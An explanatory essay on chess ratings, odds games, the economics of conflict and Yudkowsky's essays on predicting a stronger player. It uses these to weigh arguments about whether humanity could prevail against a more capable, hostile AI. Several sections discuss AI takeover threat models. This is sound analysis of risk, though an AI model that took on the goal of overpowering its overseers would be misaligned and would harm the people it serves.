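# Chess ratings and material-odds games as models of conflict between unequal agents

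## What do chess ratings and odds games have to do with conflict between unequal agents?

A chess rating (players usually say "Elo", after the physicist Arpad Elo) measures playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how they will score against each other. In a material-odds game, the stronger player accepts a handicap by starting without one or more pieces. These games show how much extra force the weaker player needs to make up for the gap in skill.

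Few other contests have measurements like these. Nobody can refight a war a hundred times, or remove a tenth of one army to see what changes, but chess players can do the equivalent in an afternoon. This is why some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use chess as a model of conflict between people and a more capable machine.

### A perfect opponent or merely a better one

These writers imagine different machines. Some picture an opponent with no weakness that a human could plan around. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry on an AI alignment reference site, defines an agent as "efficient" relative to you if it "never makes a real error that you can systematically predict". Such an agent could also foresee and correct any flaw that you could foresee in it. According to Arbital, no such agent exists outside very limited domains such as tic-tac-toe. Chess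 programs are efficient relative to an ordinary player, who will never spot a mistake in their play. They are not efficient relative to humanity as a whole, because a grandmaster with hours to think may be right that an odd-looking move is bad.

Other arguments assume much less about the machine's ability. A commenter on the Arbital entry objected that very few arguments about superintelligence rest on efficiency, and that the safety problem does not change in kind once a machine becomes smarter than people in every way. The essay *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that a machine only slightly more consistent in its decisions than any combination of humans opposing it would, over time, come to decide what happens. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, described his defeat in similar terms. Fortune (2018) quoted him as saying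 that the computer "doesn't have to be perfect, it has to be better", by which he meant that it has to make fewer mistakes than the human.

Chess is a good place to test the second kind of argument, because the best engines (chess-playing programs) are far above every human and still imperfect. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives an example involving Stockfish, one of the strongest engines. In the position it describes, White has extra pieces but no way to break through, and Black can shuffle the king back and forth for ever. A beginner can see the draw. Stockfish scores the position as winning for White until its search reaches the point where the rules end the game. AlphaZero, the program with which DeepMind crushed an earlier Stockfish in 2017, was not invincible either. It lost 24 of 1,200 games against that weaker engine, according to *To what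 extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*

People have drawn two rival lessons from this. The first is that you cannot expect to beat a superior opponent. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, attributes this view to Robert Miles, who compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster and thought it pointless to discuss the details of the fight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, wrote in TIME in March 2023 that humanity facing a hostile superhuman intelligence would be like "a 10-year-old trying to play chess against Stockfish 15", and that the likely result would be total loss. A summary of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025) makes the same comparison but replaces the child with the best human players.

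The second lesson, from titotal's reply to Miles, is that you can win if you are given an extra queen. A player at roughly the level of a casual club member, titotal beat Stockfish with that advantage. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* reaches the same view by calculation. It argues that AlphaZero was superhuman only when both sides started with equal forces, and that a grandmaster should reliably beat it if it began without its queen.

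The two lessons about chess are compatible, since the first concerns games on equal terms and the second games at odds. The two camps disagree about how much extra force makes up for a given gap in skill, and about which sort of game a conflict with an AI would resemble. The example of the child against Stockfish doesn't help with either question, because it assumes an enormous gap in skill and gives the child no extra pieces. The queen-odds example is hard to apply outside chess because nobody knows what would count as a queen there, as titotal admits. Several commenters on the LessWrong version of the post, *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, also pointed out that Stockfish's developers never designed it to play with missing pieces, and that engines trained to do so are far harder to beat.

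### The chess needed to follow the argument

Each side starts with a king, a queen, two rooks, two bishops, two knights and eight pawns. The aim is checkmate, an attack on the enemy king from which it cannot escape, though good players usually resign before that happens. Players value everything except the king in points: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, which makes 39 a side. These points are a rough guide to whether an exchange is worth making and are not part of the rules. A player who starts without a knight has 36 points against the opponent's 39, without a rook 34, and without the queen 30. Small advantages can become large ones, because a pawn that reaches the far side of the board can become a queen.

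Many games are drawn. The players may agree to a draw, the same position may come up three times, or the side to move may have no legal move while its king is not under attack. A player can also claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, the rule that finally corrected Stockfish in the example above. A win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. A player's expected score is the predicted average number of points per game, which is not the same as the chance of winning. Ten draws give a score of 50%, as do five wins and five losses.

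Strong players draw often, and engines playing one another draw even more often. Nobody has solved chess, but most experts think a game from the normal starting position is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. A player who gives up a knight at the start can draw or win only if the opponent makes mistakes.

Mistakes depend heavily on the time control, which is the thinking time each player has for the game. Bullet games give about a minute, blitz games a few minutes, rapid games ten minutes or more, and classical games an hour or more. The notation 3'+2" means three minutes plus two seconds per move. Short games favour engines. In 1998 the program Rebel 10 played eight games against Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world. Rebel won the four blitz games 3–1 and the two rapid games 1½–½, but Anand won the two classical games 1½–½. With so few games, the split could be partly luck,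 though it fits the general experience of that decade.

FIDE, the international chess federation, keeps the official human ratings and awards titles for life to players who reach certain levels. These are the landmarks:

| Player | Approximate rating |
|---|---|
| titotal, by an online conversion | 1100 |
| Master | 2200 |
| FIDE Master | 2300 |
| International Master | 2400 |
| Grandmaster | 2500 |
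| Magnus Carlsen at his peak, the human record | 2882 |
| Stockfish | 3650 to 3700 |

Ratings are comparable only among players who have played each other or common opponents. Chess websites use separate scales, so a 1600 rating on Lichess may correspond to a much lower FIDE rating.

### How engines passed the best humans

A chess engine builds a tree of possible continuations: its own moves, the replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on for many moves. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches and plays the move that leads to the best result it can force. Stockfish searches very fast and scores positions with a small neural network. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) searches far fewer positions and relies on a much larger network. Both are free and open to anyone.

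The first chess programs lost to beginners, but by the early 1980s the best played at master level. Kasparov easily beat Deep Thought in 1989. In 1996 he lost a game to its successor, Deep Blue, but won the match, and in 1997 he lost the rematch 3½–2½. He still drew two matches against commercial programs in 2003, and humans could hope for a good result until late 2006, when the world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz after overlooking a checkmate in one move. In 2009 a program running on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (The New York Review of Books, 2010), Kasparov wrote that a $50 program for a home PC would crush most grandmasters.

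The gap between chess engines and the best humans has kept growing. TechSpot puts Stockfish at about 3653, nearly 800 points above Carlsen's peak. But FIDE no longer accepts games between humans and computers for its ratings, so engines get their ratings mostly by playing other engines, and the 800-point difference is an extrapolation from one group of players to another. Engines are clearly stronger, but the exact gap is uncertain, and games without a handicap are too one-sided to measure it well.

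### Giving odds

Long before computers, chess players used handicaps to make one-sided games more even. At "knight odds", the stronger player, the odds-giver, removes one of their own knights before the first move, while the weaker player, the odds-receiver, keeps the full set. Rook odds and queen odds work the same way. Smaller handicaps include "pawn and move", in which the odds-giver plays without one particular pawn and lets the other side move first.

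Odds were an ordinary part of chess in the 18th and early 19th centuries. François-André Philidor, the leading player of the 18th century, gave odds in the vast majority of his games, and about 15% of the surviving games of the American master Paul Morphy are odds games. One reason was that people played for money, and an amateur who was sure to lose on level terms might bet if the master began without a rook. In 1849 the English master Howard Staunton published a 510-page book largely about odds games. The handicaps also served as the first rating system, expressing skill in terms of material a century or more before the Elo scale. Players called an amateur a "Rook player" or a "Pawn and move player", according to the odds that person needed against a master, much as people now speak of a 1200 or an 1800 player.

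The custom of giving material odds faded in the later 19th century and had nearly vanished by the late 20th. The chess writer Macon Shibut gives three reasons. Chess clocks offered a neater handicap, since the stronger player could take less time. The Soviet Union, which paid for much of the best chess of the 20th century, wanted its masters to be cultural figures rather than hustlers. Players also came to study chess as a search for the best move, which made a game that starts from a lost position seem pointless or even distasteful. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped write the engine Komodo, adds that the standard of play rose until masters could no longer give a whole piece to a strong opponent.

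Chess engines brought odds games back, because grandmasters needed a handicap to have a real game against them. In March 2007 the engine Rybka gave the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest a pawn in each game and won the match. In June 2008 it gave a knight to a weaker player, the FIDE Master John Meyer, and lost all four games. The handicap that engines can overcome has grown much larger, especially since November 2023, when versions of Leela that start without a knight began playing the public on Lichess.

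### What counts as a modest gap

The gap between Stockfish and Carlsen is very wide, but some arguments about AI concern a much narrower one. From here on, a "modest gap" means a difference in ability small enough that the weaker side would still take a noticeable share of contests on equal terms. In chess, that means up to about 400 rating points. The weaker player's expected score is about one point in eleven games at a 400-point gap, compared with about one in a hundred at 800. The 400-point limit is somewhat arbitrary, and 300 or 500 would work nearly as well.

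Carlsen's peak rating was a little under 400 points above a typical grandmaster's, so by this measure even the strongest human on record was only modestly better than an ordinary professional. Narrower gaps are still easy to underestimate. In Yudkowsky's 2025 parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a small-town player named Mr. Humman puts his odds against a visiting International Master at 40 to 60. A neighbour looks this up and finds that those odds would require a rating of about 2330, only 70 points below the visitor's and higher than most players ever reach. Mr. Humman is far weaker than that, and he loses without understanding why.

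The word "slightly" in *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* may also understate the gap the essay describes. The essay uses a team video game, Dota 2, in which (on its rough figures) an extra 1,500 rating points for one player raise the team's odds of winning from even to three to one. It multiplies eight such steps to reach odds of 6,561 to one, but eight steps are the distance from an average player to the top of the scale. A single step is closer to what most people would call slightly better, and it leaves the weaker side winning a quarter of the time. A small edge becomes decisive only if it acts repeatedly, with each gain making the next one easier, and whether a conflict works that way is a separate question from how skilled the two sides are.

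## How does a rating gap become a chance of winning?

The standard formula takes the gap D between two players' ratings and gives the stronger player's expected score E:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

If the players have equal ratings, D is 0, the power of ten is 1 and E is one half. As the gap grows, E rises towards 1 but never reaches it. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change any prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between ratings.

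| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score | Ratio of the two players' scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57% | 1.33 to 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.78 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.16 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |

### Where the formula comes from

The formula is a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for comparing things in pairs. Leave draws aside for now. Give each player a positive number s for strength, and let A's chance of beating B be A's share of their combined strength:

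s_A / (s_A + s_B)

If player A beats player B with probability s_A/(s_A + s_B), where s is a player's strength, then a player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. Strength is related to rating R by s = 10^(R/400). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by s_A gives 1/(1 + s_B/s_A). The ratio s_B/s_A equals 10^((R_B − R_A)/400), or 10^(−D/400), where D = R_A − R_B is the rating gap. Substituting this gives the rating formula, 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

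Ratings are logarithms of strength because odds multiply and people find it easier to add. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, derived the curve from an example with three players. If X outscores Y by 2 to 1 and Y outscores Z by 3 to 1, then under the model X should outscore Z by 6 to 1. On a logarithmic scale, the gap from X to Z is the gap from X to Y plus the gap from Y to Z.

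A 400-point gap therefore means odds of 10 to 1, and an 800-point gap means 100 to 1. The odds double about every 120 points. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* multiplied odds in the same way across eight steps of 3 to 1. Each of those steps is 191 points on the chess scale, so all eight come to about 1,530 points, roughly the gap between a 1350-rated club player and Carlsen at his peak.

The idea that odds multiply in this way is an assumption about the players. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gives rock-paper-scissors as a game where the assumption fails completely. Rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, yet rock loses to paper, so no set of ratings can describe the three.

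Elo began with a different curve. He assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game around an average, following the normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 200 points. The difference between two players' performances then also follows a bell curve, and the weaker player wins when they perform better than the stronger one in that game. At a gap of 200 points, the odds are 3.17 to 1 in the stronger player's favor. This is close to the square root of ten (3.16), a coincidence that Elo noted makes the two curves easy to compare.

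The two curves agree closely up to about 300 points and then separate. At 600 points, the bell curve gives the stronger player odds of 58 to 1, while the Bradley–Terry formula gives 32 to 1. Elo thought the Bradley–Terry formula might describe large gaps better, though he knew of no experiment that had settled it. The official table in FIDE's rating regulations (2023) still follows the bell curve and rounds the stronger player's expected score to 100% at any gap above 735 points. So a figure such as "99% at 800 points" depends partly on which curve is used.

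### How ratings change after a game

A rating is an estimate, and each result corrects it:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

The factor K sets the size of the correction. FIDE uses 40 for newcomers and most juniors, 20 for other players below 2400, and 10 for anyone who has reached 2400.

When a 2500-rated player faces a 2400-rated one, with K at 10 for both, the higher-rated player's expected score is 0.64. That player gains 3.6 points for a win and loses 1.4 for a draw or 6.4 for a defeat, and the opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. If the 2500 player really is 100 points better, the gains and losses cancel over many games. If the two are equal, the 2500 player loses an average of 1.4 points a game at first, and less as the ratings converge. At a gap of 400 points, the favourite gains 0.9 for a win and loses 9.1 for a defeat,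 so it takes ten wins to make up for one loss.

A large K lets a rating follow a fast-improving player, but it also makes the rating jump about with luck. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, show that the rule has a firmer basis than its simplicity suggests. Each update is a small step towards the ratings under which the observed results would have been most likely. (Statisticians call this the maximum-likelihood estimate.)

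### Why expected score differs from the chance of winning

Because a draw counts as half a point, very different mixtures of results can give the same expected score. All of these are consistent with a 100-point gap:

| Share of games drawn | Stronger player wins | Weaker player wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% |
| 46% | 41% | 13% |
| 70% | 29% | 1% |

The middle row comes from Szczecinski and Djebbi. Elo never specified what his method assumes about draws, but they found that its update rule fits a model in which the stronger player wins with probability E², loses with probability (1 − E)² and otherwise draws. Two equal players would then draw half their games.

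Real draw rates vary a great deal with the level of play. In *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, Glickman (2025) examined 19,453 international tournament games between players no more than 200 points apart. Draws became more common as the players' average rating rose, even after allowing for the gap between their ratings. Glickman then fitted a model to 24,888 games from the US Open. The fitted formula gives a draw rate of 24% for two equal players rated about 1500, 28% at about 1850, and about a third at 2200. The paper prints 49% for the 1850 case, but that looks like an arithmetic slip.

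According to Harvard Gazette's *Breaking chess's rating stalemate* (2026), more than 70% of games between elite grandmasters end in draws, as did all twelve games of the 2018 world championship match. In correspondence chess, where players can take days over a move and now rely heavily on engines, about 95% of games are drawn. An official of the international correspondence federation told the Harvard Gazette that strong players struggle to win "even against a relatively weaker player". When both sides can defend very well, a real difference in skill may barely show in the score. Since 2023, the federation has used a rating system designed by Glickman that accounts for the players' strength when it predicts draws.

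Whether a draw is good or bad depends on what each side needs. In the last row of the table, the weaker player wins 1 game in 100 but avoids defeat in 71. A 100-point gap with many draws is therefore comfortable for a weaker side that only has to survive and nearly hopeless for one that has to win, although the expected score is the same in both cases.

### How the form of the contest changes what a gap is worth

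Even without draws, the same rating gap can almost guarantee success or barely help, depending on the number of games and what counts as success. The next table is calculated on the assumption that every game has a winner and that no game's result affects another.

| Rating gap | Stronger side wins a single game | Wins most of 25 games | Wins five in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57% | 77% | 6% |
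| 100 | 64% | 93% | 11% |
| 200 | 76% | 99.8% | 25% |
| 400 | 91% | over 99.99% | 62% |
| 800 | 99% | over 99.99% | 95% |

A long match averages out luck, so a side with a 100-point edge wins the match 93% of the time, even though it loses more than a third of single games. Having to win every game instead lowers the stronger side's chances. With the same edge, it wins five games in a row only about one time in nine, and even with a 400-point edge it fails more than a third of the time. The weaker side would do far worse under the same requirement, winning five in a row about once in 165 attempts at a 100-point gap.

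This matters for any argument that a slightly better opponent must win. A modest gap is close to decisive when the two sides fight a long series of small engagements and only the total counts. But it does little to protect the stronger side if that side has to carry out a five-step plan that any single failure would ruin.

A third kind of contest continues until one side is a certain number of wins ahead, rather like a war of attrition in which each victory takes one unit from the loser. The odds of winning the contest are the odds of winning a single game raised to the power of the required lead, which has the same effect as multiplying the rating gap by that lead. With a 100-point gap, the stronger side's odds in a single game are 1.78 to 1. If the required lead is four, its odds of winning the contest are 1.78 × 1.78 × 1.78 × 1.78, or 10 to 1, the same as in a single game with a 400-point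 gap.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that games are independent. Suppose instead that one side has a plan the other cannot answer, so every game has the same result. The 100-point favourite then wins a 25-game match 64% of the time instead of 93%, while its chance of five straight wins rises from 11% to 64%. Real opponents probably fall somewhere in between, since they repeat some mistakes and learn from others.

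### The same mathematics in the economics of conflict

Economists who study conflict have their own version of the rating formula, called a contest success function. It calculates each side's chance of winning, or its share of the prize, from the resources each side commits. Gordon Tullock developed the first well-known version while studying rent-seeking, the effort people put into capturing a prize such as a monopoly licence. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applied the idea to wars, strikes, lawsuits, election campaigns and sibling rivalry, and compared two forms of the function.

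Tullock's is the ratio form. If the two sides commit resources C1 and C2, the first side's chance is

p1 = C1^m / (C1^m + C2^m)

This is the Bradley–Terry model with C^m in place of strength. The exponent m measures how much an advantage in resources counts. A side with twice the resources wins 67% of the time if m is 1, 80% if m is 2 and 89% if m is 3. As m grows without limit, the larger force becomes certain to win. Hirshleifer identifies this as the assumption behind Lanchester's equations, a mathematical model of battle from 1916.

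Hirshleifer's alternative is the difference form:

p1 = 1 / (1 + e^(k(C2 − C1)))

Apart from the choice of units, this is the rating formula with resources in place of ratings. The constant k, like the 400 in Elo's version, sets how much each extra unit improves the odds of winning.

The ratio form measures an advantage by the ratio of the two sides' strengths, and the difference form measures it by the gap between them. In the ratio form with m at 1, a side with 110 units against 100 wins 52% of the time, but a side with 1,010 against 1,000 has an almost even chance. In the difference form with k at 0.04, one of the values Hirshleifer uses, ten extra units give a 60% chance of winning whether the armies are small or large.

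The two forms also give very different results when one side doesn't fight. Under the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything if its opponent commits anything at all, while under the difference form it still keeps something. If k is 0.04 and the opponent commits 100 units, it gets about 2%. Hirshleifer argued that the ratio form suits idealised battles, on a uniform field with full information and weapons that never lose their effect, and that the difference form suits conflicts with places to hide, poor information and a winner who gets tired or distracted. He also thought the difference form better captured the large gain a side makes when its army goes from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. In that form an extra unit is worth most when the forces are equal, while in the ratio form it is worth most when the side is still smaller than its enemy.

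Hirshleifer objected to the ratio form mainly because it rules out peace. If both sides commit nothing and share the prize equally, either can take all of it by committing the smallest possible amount. In the difference form, a tiny commitment brings only a tiny gain, so both sides may prefer to commit nothing. One side may also rationally give in. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first commits about 66 units and takes 93% of the prize. The second commits nothing and keeps 7%, because resisting would use up more than it gained.

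The right form depends on the conflict. Ewerhart and Sun note in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* that research on conflict often assumes the kind of randomness that leads to the ratio form, but that Hirshleifer's form may be equally plausible in some cases.

Some direct evidence comes from Hex, a board game that cannot end in a draw. Jones trained about 200 versions of an AlphaZero-style program to play it, using different amounts of computing power and boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Over the range where extra computing power helped, a tenfold increase added about 500 rating points. The ratio form predicts a fixed gain for each tenfold increase, and a gain of 500 points corresponds to an m of about 1.25. At that rate, a program with twice its opponent's computing power should win about 70% of games, which Jones rounds to two thirds.

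Jones compares this with a toy contest in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins exactly two thirds of the time, which fits Tullock's formula with m equal to 1. Perhaps each program has a pool of strategies that grows with its computing power, and the one that finds the better strategy wins. Jones says the similarity may be a coincidence. The pattern does not hold for the weakest or strongest programs. The weakest play no better than chance until they have enough computing power to learn anything, and the strongest play perfectly on these small boards, so more computing power cannot help them.

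The choice of form affects how much extra force should make up for a gap in skill. Hirshleifer left skill out of his equations, though he noted that a coefficient for effectiveness could be added. One simple way to include skill is to multiply the more skilled player's odds by the odds the rating formula gives, so a 400-point gap multiplies them by ten. In the ratio form, the less skilled player then needs a fixed multiple of the other's resources to make the contest even, which is ten if m is 1 or about three if m is 2. In the difference form, the less skilled player needs a fixed number of extra units, about 58 if k is 0.04. That is 58% more than an opponent with 100 units has, but only 6% more than an opponent with 1,000.

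## How can one predict who wins without predicting the moves?

The rating formula predicts a result from the two players' ratings, without using the moves. People make the same kind of prediction when they bet on the better player in a game they couldn't follow. Yudkowsky examined how this is possible in three essays from October 2008, and writers on AI risk still rely on his argument.

### Kasparov, Mr. G and the drive to the airport

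In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not in the running for world champion. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell the two apart by their moves. To guess either player's next move, he can only pick the best move he can find, so he makes the same guess for both. The puzzle is what his belief that Kasparov is better consists of.

Yudkowsky answers that his prediction is about how the game will end. Every possible final position is a win for Kasparov, a win for Mr. G or a draw. Yudkowsky has no idea which position the game will end in, but he can still put most of his probability on a win for Kasparov, and a draw or a loss would count against that prediction. The better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on a Kasparov win.

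The difference between two players' ratings gives their expected scores without predicting any moves. Kasparov's rating reached 2820 in 1997, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. That is 320 points above a typical grandmaster's, which gives him an expected score of 86% against one. If draws follow the model implicit in Elo's update rule, he wins about three games in four, draws most of the rest and loses about one in fifty.

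Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict which way the car will go at each junction, yet you are confident enough of arriving that you have booked a flight. Usually, if you can predict an outcome, you can also predict the steps leading to it. If someone turns a coin over once a minute, starting from heads, you know it will show heads after a hundred minutes, and you can use the same rule to predict what it will show at every minute in between. With the drive, you can predict only the end, and you can do so without even knowing where in the city you started.

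### Vinge's principle

Yudkowsky could not have predicted Kasparov's moves even with more effort. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* holds that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, you could play those moves yourself and be as good as Deep Blue. You aren't that good, so you can't predict its move in every position. Deep Blue's engineers also gave up the ability to predict its exact moves when they made it play better than they did.

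The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes the editor's rejection letter: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Predicting a player's exact moves is harder than playing as well as they do. As Yudkowsky points out in *Expected Creative Surprises*, you would also have to reproduce their particular mistakes, which is a problem of psychology rather than chess. For the same reason, a stronger player can't always predict a weaker one. A commenter on *Aiming at the Target* remarked that Kasparov would know that a beginner would eventually leave a piece undefended, but not when.

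Yudkowsky plays about two games of chess a year, but he can still predict some things about Kasparov's moves. He can say that Kasparov is more likely to open by advancing the king's pawn than the pawn in front of the king's knight, and that Kasparov won't allow checkmate on the next move. He is less sure that Kasparov will protect his queen, because there might be a good reason to give it up.

A commenter on the Arbital entry objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its program with pencil and paper. That is true, but anyone who did so could also play as well as Deep Blue, though far too slowly for any chess clock. The principle applies to people with the tools and time they actually have. Someone with a copy of the engine on a laptop can predict its moves well, and can also play about as well as it does.

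*On Controllability of AI* (2020) turns the principle into a short proof. A person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. The proof doesn't account for time or tools, so the pencil-and-paper objection also applies here. The paper allows that people could predict such a system better than chance.

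In a TED talk, Yudkowsky compared a fight between people and a more intelligent machine to a chess game between an audience member and Stockfish. He could name the winner of the chess game but not the moves that would decide it, and he gave the same explanation for being unable to describe the course of the fight (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*). The survey *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the same idea to explain why it is hard to describe concretely what a misaligned AI would do.

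### RandomBlue

Being unable to predict an opponent's moves is not enough reason to expect to lose. Arbital shows this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue, based on a similar example in *Expected Creative Surprises*.

Suppose you are playing Deep Blue, and before each of its turns you write down a probability for every legal move. Your forecast can be accurate in a weak sense even if you know nothing. If there are 20 legal moves and you give each 5%, the moves you call 5% likely will happen 5% of the time. You can usually do better by giving lower probabilities to moves that look terrible. Now replace Deep Blue with RandomBlue, a computer that picks each move at random using your probabilities, so that it plays a move you rated at 30% three times in ten.

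In any given position, you assign the same probabilities to RandomBlue's moves as to Deep Blue's, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

Suppose that ten times in a game, you narrow Deep Blue's options to three moves, only one of which is sound, and you can't tell which. You give each a probability of one third. RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random according to your probabilities, will find the sound move all ten times in about one game in 59,000. Deep Blue will find it nearly every time, because its search can tell the three moves apart. You believe that whichever move Deep Blue picks will probably be sound, but no list of probabilities for the three moves can express that belief.

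RandomBlue is even weaker than you, because you would always play the best move you could see, while RandomBlue plays that move only as often as you expected Deep Blue to.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, though their goal was to build a program that plays like a person. They trained the program, Allie, on 91 million online blitz games to predict the next move of a human player with a given rating. Its top prediction matched the human's move 55.7% of the time. Several versions of Allie then played on Lichess. The table gives each version's performance rating, which is the rating that would explain its score against the opponents it met.

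| How Allie chose its moves | Against players rated 1100 | Against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| At random from its forecast | 1134 | 2136 |
| Always its top guess for a 2500-rated player | 1799 | 2260 |
| Forecast combined with a search of future moves | 1196 | 2528 |

The first version is a real RandomBlue. Against 2500-rated players, it drew its moves at random from a forecast of how players at that level move, and it performed 364 points below them. It scored 11.1% against players above 2400. It was about even with weak players, presumably because they do make the kinds of mistakes that a random draw produces. Always playing the most likely move in the forecast recovered 124 points against the strong players, and only the version that looked ahead reached their level.

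*Transcendence* (2024) found that chess models trained on human games outperformed the players they had learned from when the models' moves were chosen mostly from those they rated most likely. The paper attributes this to removing errors and found no sign of new reasoning. People make different mistakes in the same position, so the most popular move is often better than a typical player's choice, while sampling at random from the moves people play reproduces their mistakes.

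### Why the observer has to have limited computing power

An observer with unlimited computing power could not expect different results from Deep Blue and RandomBlue while making the same forecasts for both. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves:

P(game) = p(move 1) × p(move 2, given move 1) × p(move 3, given moves 1 and 2) × …

If you have decided how you will play in every position, your forecasts of the opponent's moves determine the probability of every complete game. Your chance of winning is the sum of the probabilities of the games you win. If your forecasts for two opponents are the same in every position, your chance of beating each must also be the same.

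Nobody can do this sum, because there are far too many possible games. You forecast moves only for the position in front of you, and your belief that Deep Blue will win comes from other evidence, such as its past results. An observer with unlimited computing power would also know which of the three moves in the earlier example was sound, and would give that move nearly all the probability when forecasting Deep Blue. A RandomBlue built from that forecast would play as well as Deep Blue.

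A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises* suggested treating the situation as one of asymmetric information, in which one side knows something the other doesn't. Someone trading shares with a company insider, for example, can't guess whether the insider will buy or sell, but should expect to lose money either way. In chess both players see the whole board, so the weaker player lacks only knowledge of what follows from the position, and could work that out with enough time.

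### What a surprising move tells you

Yudkowsky writes that he would chuckle if the random player made a move he had thought very unlikely, and groan if Kasparov did. The reason, according to Arbital, is that Deep Blue plays a move only if it rates that move above all the others. If it plays a move you thought poor instead of the one you thought best, the most likely explanation is that the move is better than you realised. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, so its choice gives you no reason to think better of the move.

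Suppose, with invented numbers, that your opponent leaves a queen where you can take it, and you think that giving up the queen in positions like this has a 1% chance of being sound.

| Opponent | Plays the move if it is sound | Plays it if it is a blunder | Your forecast of the move | Chance it is sound, once played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Always | 1 time in 10,000 | 1.0% | 99% |
| RandomBlue | 1 time in 100 | 1 time in 100 | 1.0% | 1% |
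| A good but fallible player | Half the time | 1 time in 100 | 1.5% | 34% |

The first two opponents surprise you equally, but you should draw opposite conclusions about them, so surprise alone is not evidence of skill. Yudkowsky (2015) similarly notes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that an AI might be unpredictable only because it searches among options that people find hard to think about, and still be less competent than they are.

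Kasparov may have made this mistake against the real Deep Blue. Near the end of the first game of their 1997 match, Deep Blue was losing and had found the move that would hold out longest. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, recalled on UALR Public Radio (2014) that it switched to a completely different move at the last second. A bug caused the switch, but Kasparov took the move as a sign of superior intelligence, according to the writer Nate Silver (quoted in Boyd 2015). The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* adds that the bug made the program choose at random, though a poster in the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?* doubted that anyone would program an engine to do that.

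Kasparov won that game. In the next one he resigned a position he might have drawn, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. Nobody can show that the odd move made him resign, and Boyd thinks its exact effect will never be known. But if Silver's account is right, Kasparov, the best player in the world, mistook a software fault for deep planning.

Yudkowsky himself had to qualify a judgement of this kind. In March 2016, during the Go match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, he wrote about games that look even to human players but that the machine eventually wins. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game. In a note to *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) said that the way it lost had at least partly invalidated the essay.

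### What the prediction requires

Predicting the winner requires knowing what the other side wants. In *Aiming at the Target*, Yudkowsky notes that if you don't know whether Kasparov is playing white or black, you can't say which colour will win, which is different from predicting a draw. Similarly, the prediction that a friend will get you to the airport in time fails if the friend secretly wants you to miss the flight. You can still make weaker predictions if you know less about the goal. Arbital's example is an alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables, which you could recognise as well designed for moving energy without knowing what the energy was for.

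You also need evidence of skill in the domain of the contest. An excellent driver may get lost in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky says in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a chess engine might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over.

The domain must leave room for greater skill to affect the result. In tic-tac-toe, a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy. Chance can also limit the effect of skill. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) considers a ball bouncing between three round bumpers with a radius of 2 cm, set 5 cm apart. Any uncertainty about the ball's position grows at least fivefold with each bounce. An error the width of an atom becomes 2.4 cm after twelve bounces, which is more than a bumper's radius, so no intelligence could predict the path any further. Expert players still beat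 novices by catching the ball on the flippers and aiming for ramps where its path is predictable. AI Impacts adds that even where exact prediction is impossible, a skilled agent may be able to predict something else, such as averages.

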